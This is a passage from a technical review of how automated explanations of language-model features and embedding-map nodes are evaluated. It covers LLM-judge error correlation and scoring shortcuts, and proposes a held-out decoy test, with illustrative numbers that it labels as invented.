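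A low ICC can also arise because the features are all about equally easy to explain. If the variance within a feature is 1, the ICC is 0.9 when the variance between features is 9, but only 0.5 when that is also 1. So although the table shows that picking the best-scoring explanations from a single draw is close to choosing at random, it doesn't show that every individual score is very inaccurate.

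### When the edited text is the problem

A second corpus gives the model different ordinary sentences, but an edit can produce a sentence that isn't ordinary. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) describes how this undermines a common test of faithfulness. The tester keeps only the words an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model still makes the same prediction. "After dinner, they are not" might shrink to "dinner not". If the prediction changes, the explanation may have left out an important word, or the model may be reacting to a fragment unlike its training data.

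Filling the gaps with a padding marker or a random word biases the test towards explanations that pick words far in meaning from the filler, because replacing those words makes the biggest change. Amara and colleagues suggest checking that the shortened texts are in-distribution, or retraining the model on them. Retraining puts these texts in the training distribution, but the result then describes a model with different weights.

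Even a grammatical edit can change more than the researcher intended. For example, replacing "their friends" with "them" in a sentence about students removes the information that the people are friends. Edits that add or move words also change word positions, which can affect an embedding directly. Explainable Mapper's two trajectories for "until" have this problem.

There is also no neutral way to decide which edits are small. Amara and colleagues discuss choosing a replacement within a fixed distance in an embedding space, but note that the radius is subjective and that no one is certain which layers capture meaning. When Conti and colleagues swapped tokens, they defined a minimal change using the same space they were charting.

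Cutting a snippet out of a longer text can affect a sparse autoencoder's output even if the snippet's wording stays the same. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) points out that the first position in a transformer often has extremely large activations. If a sparse autoencoder is trained on texts with a start marker and then run on snippets without one, it treats the first real word as that outlier.

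A matched control would help in most of these cases. Suppose that moving sentences from a financial context to a medical one shifts their embeddings by 6 units on average (the numbers here are invented). The control would be edits that keep the financial context but change as many words and produce sentences that are equally improbable under a language model. If those edits shift the embeddings by 5 units, most of the original shift has little to do with the change of context. Gurnee and colleagues used such a control when they compared "@@" with other two-character sequences.

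### Shared errors between models

In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) go further than Explainable Mapper by building their chart entirely from explanations. They gave GPT-5-mini up to 16 text passages for each of 36,864 features of the model SmolLM2 and asked for a short description of each feature. Another model embedded the descriptions, and a hierarchical version of UMAP laid them out. Two features are therefore close on the chart if their descriptions are similar, whether or not they are active on similar text.

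The prompt marked the active token in each passage with double angle brackets. Several descriptions then include these brackets in what the feature responds to, and the paper lists them among the placeholder markers in one of its clusters. GPT-5-mini very probably described the researchers' own markup. The paper doesn't test its descriptions on new text, which would quickly reveal such a mistake because ordinary text doesn't contain the brackets.

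Yan and colleagues propose cross-checking explanations across models or prompts in future work, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. A better OpenAI model would therefore be a less independent check on GPT-4o than one might hope.

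*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on the loss. Nine models labelled 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula for correlated votes gives

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

so the panel was worth about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A different type of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which choose among fixed answers instead of writing text, and the two kinds tended to fail on the same cases.

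Another check turns the explanation back into a vector. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a system by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in which one language model describes an activation and another reconstructs the activation from the description. This is a harder test than stability, since an empty description would give a poor reconstruction. Even so, the descriptions contained false claims about the text the model had read, and the rate of these claims didn't fall with training. A description can apparently contain enough correct information for a good reconstruction and still be wrong in places.

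### Explanations that predict new cases

Prediction is a better check because someone can compare the answer with the activations, but how good it is depends on the examples. *DECODE* (2026) notes that examples that activate a feature don't test whether the explanation also fits examples that don't activate it. It is also easy to write a description that fits only the examples with the strongest activations. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), people rated explanations of neurons in image models. Methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones, and the best method was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations.

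Chen shows that even a test with negative examples can be almost worthless. He examined 1,001 stored test runs for 500 features of GPT-2. In each run, a language model read an explanation and a series of snippets with some tokens marked, then judged whether the marked tokens fitted the explanation. The pipeline had centered most of the positive snippets on the token that activated the feature most strongly. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the explanation, scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

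These scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative examples, so random guessing scores 0.5. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens had marks in the negative examples, and if the marks were placed at random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880. But a rule that just counts the marks doesn't depend on that reconstruction, and it scored 0.969.

The language models could have used the middle-token rule as a shortcut, but that doesn't prove they did. In the few cases where the rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. Still, a high score on a test that allows this shortcut can't show that the explanation helped.

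Chen then cut snippets at random points in ordinary web text and had a decision model called Jev predict the activity of 49 features from their explanations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activity, compared with 0.013 when he shuffled the explanations between features. So the explanations did help predict activity on new text, though a correlation of this size accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variance. An open model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

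A model might write better explanations if it had access to the activations, which GPT-4o doesn't have in Explainable Mapper. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe features directly from their vectors and found that a model and its close variants explain that model's features best.

Successful prediction still doesn't show that the model has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the usual pipeline to Pythia models and to transformers with random weights. In many settings, the explanations scored about equally well for both, plausibly because a random network still preserves information about which token it received, so an explanation such as "active on the word 'since'" can be accurate. Any study that attributes a pattern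 to training should therefore include a comparison with random weights.

### A test with hidden members and decoys

These results suggest a stronger test for a mapper node, in which an explanation must predict which new sentences fall in the node and which fall just outside it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) already runs a similar test for features. It writes and tests explanations on separate articles, with up to 50 active examples, 50 random inactive ones and up to 50 harder ones on which a similar feature is active. Two language models each write explanations and test the other's.

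For a node, the procedure could be:

1. Set aside 50 of the node's sentences before anyone writes an explanation.
2. Choose 50 decoys from neighbouring nodes, leaving out any sentence that belongs to both. Match the focus words and sentence lengths as closely as possible, or the scorer could succeed by spotting a word.
3. Let a language model explain the remaining sentences.
4. Give the explanation and the 100 sentences, in random order and identical format, to a different model. It decides for each sentence whether the explanation fits. A person should repeat this for a sample.
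5. Have the first model explain random sets of sentences of the same size as the node, and score those explanations on the same 100 sentences.

All numbers in the following table are invented. The node comes from a reference work on countries.

| Explanation | Decoys | Members accepted | Decoys accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Economic and social conditions in countries" | Neighbouring nodes | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 55% |
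| "Economic and social conditions in countries" | Sentences from novels | 45 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 92% |
| Explanations of random sets, on average | Neighbouring nodes | 44 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 53% |
| "Growth in exports compared with the year before" | Neighbouring nodes | 41 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 84% |

The vague explanation accepts 90 per cent of the node's members but also 80 per cent of the decoys. It classifies 45 members and 10 decoys correctly, an accuracy of 55 per cent, however stable its wording. Flipping a coin for each item would do at least as well in about 18 per cent of attempts, and explanations written for random sets do only slightly worse. The vague explanation scores very well when the decoys come from novels, but this only shows that it can distinguish a reference work from fiction. The specific explanation misses more members but is far more informative about the node.

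Users can test on the hidden sentences only once, so if they chose among several explanations by test score, they would need new sentences to evaluate the one they chose. Drawing the new sentences from another corpus would also help, because the sentences hidden from the explainer still come from the text that produced the graph.

An explanation can score well on the test by naming a property that only correlates with the one causing the clustering. Suppose the embeddings cluster because the sentences contain percentages, and most sentences about export growth contain them too. An explanation about exports would then score well despite being wrong. Decoys about export growth without percentages, and hidden members with percentages but no mention of exports, would expose the error. But someone has to think of the alternative explanation before choosing these sentences. A language model could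 suggest some alternatives.

Even if an explanation is right for all 100 sentences, the model may not use the property. BERT could keep percentages in a recognizable part of the space without using that information to predict a hidden word. To test this, a researcher could predict how the model's word predictions should change when an embedding is moved from one node's average to another's, then make the move. This test would need the same precautions as the edits to the weekday and character-count curves.

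BERT-base averages 823 nodes per layer on the Factbook data, so 100 judgements per node would come to 82,300 per layer and nearly a million for all twelve layers. Also judging ten explanations of random sets for each node would multiply these totals by eleven. Explainable Mapper's current check takes about 41 minutes per layer if it handles the nodes one at a time. If every explanation that beats chance at the 5 per cent level counts as a success, about 41 of the 823 would pass by luck.

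Most nodes are also too small for the full test. They average about 33 words in BERT-base, or somewhat more because neighbouring nodes share words, and about 12 in the fine-tuned BERT. Testing small nodes would require new sentences from the same source, or a smaller test. With ten members and ten decoys, an explanation has to get about 15 of the 20 right before luck becomes an unlikely reason for its success. The solution that takes the least work is to discard unstable explanations using the consistency score, as some of the experts did, and save the full test for the few explanations that someone intends to publish.
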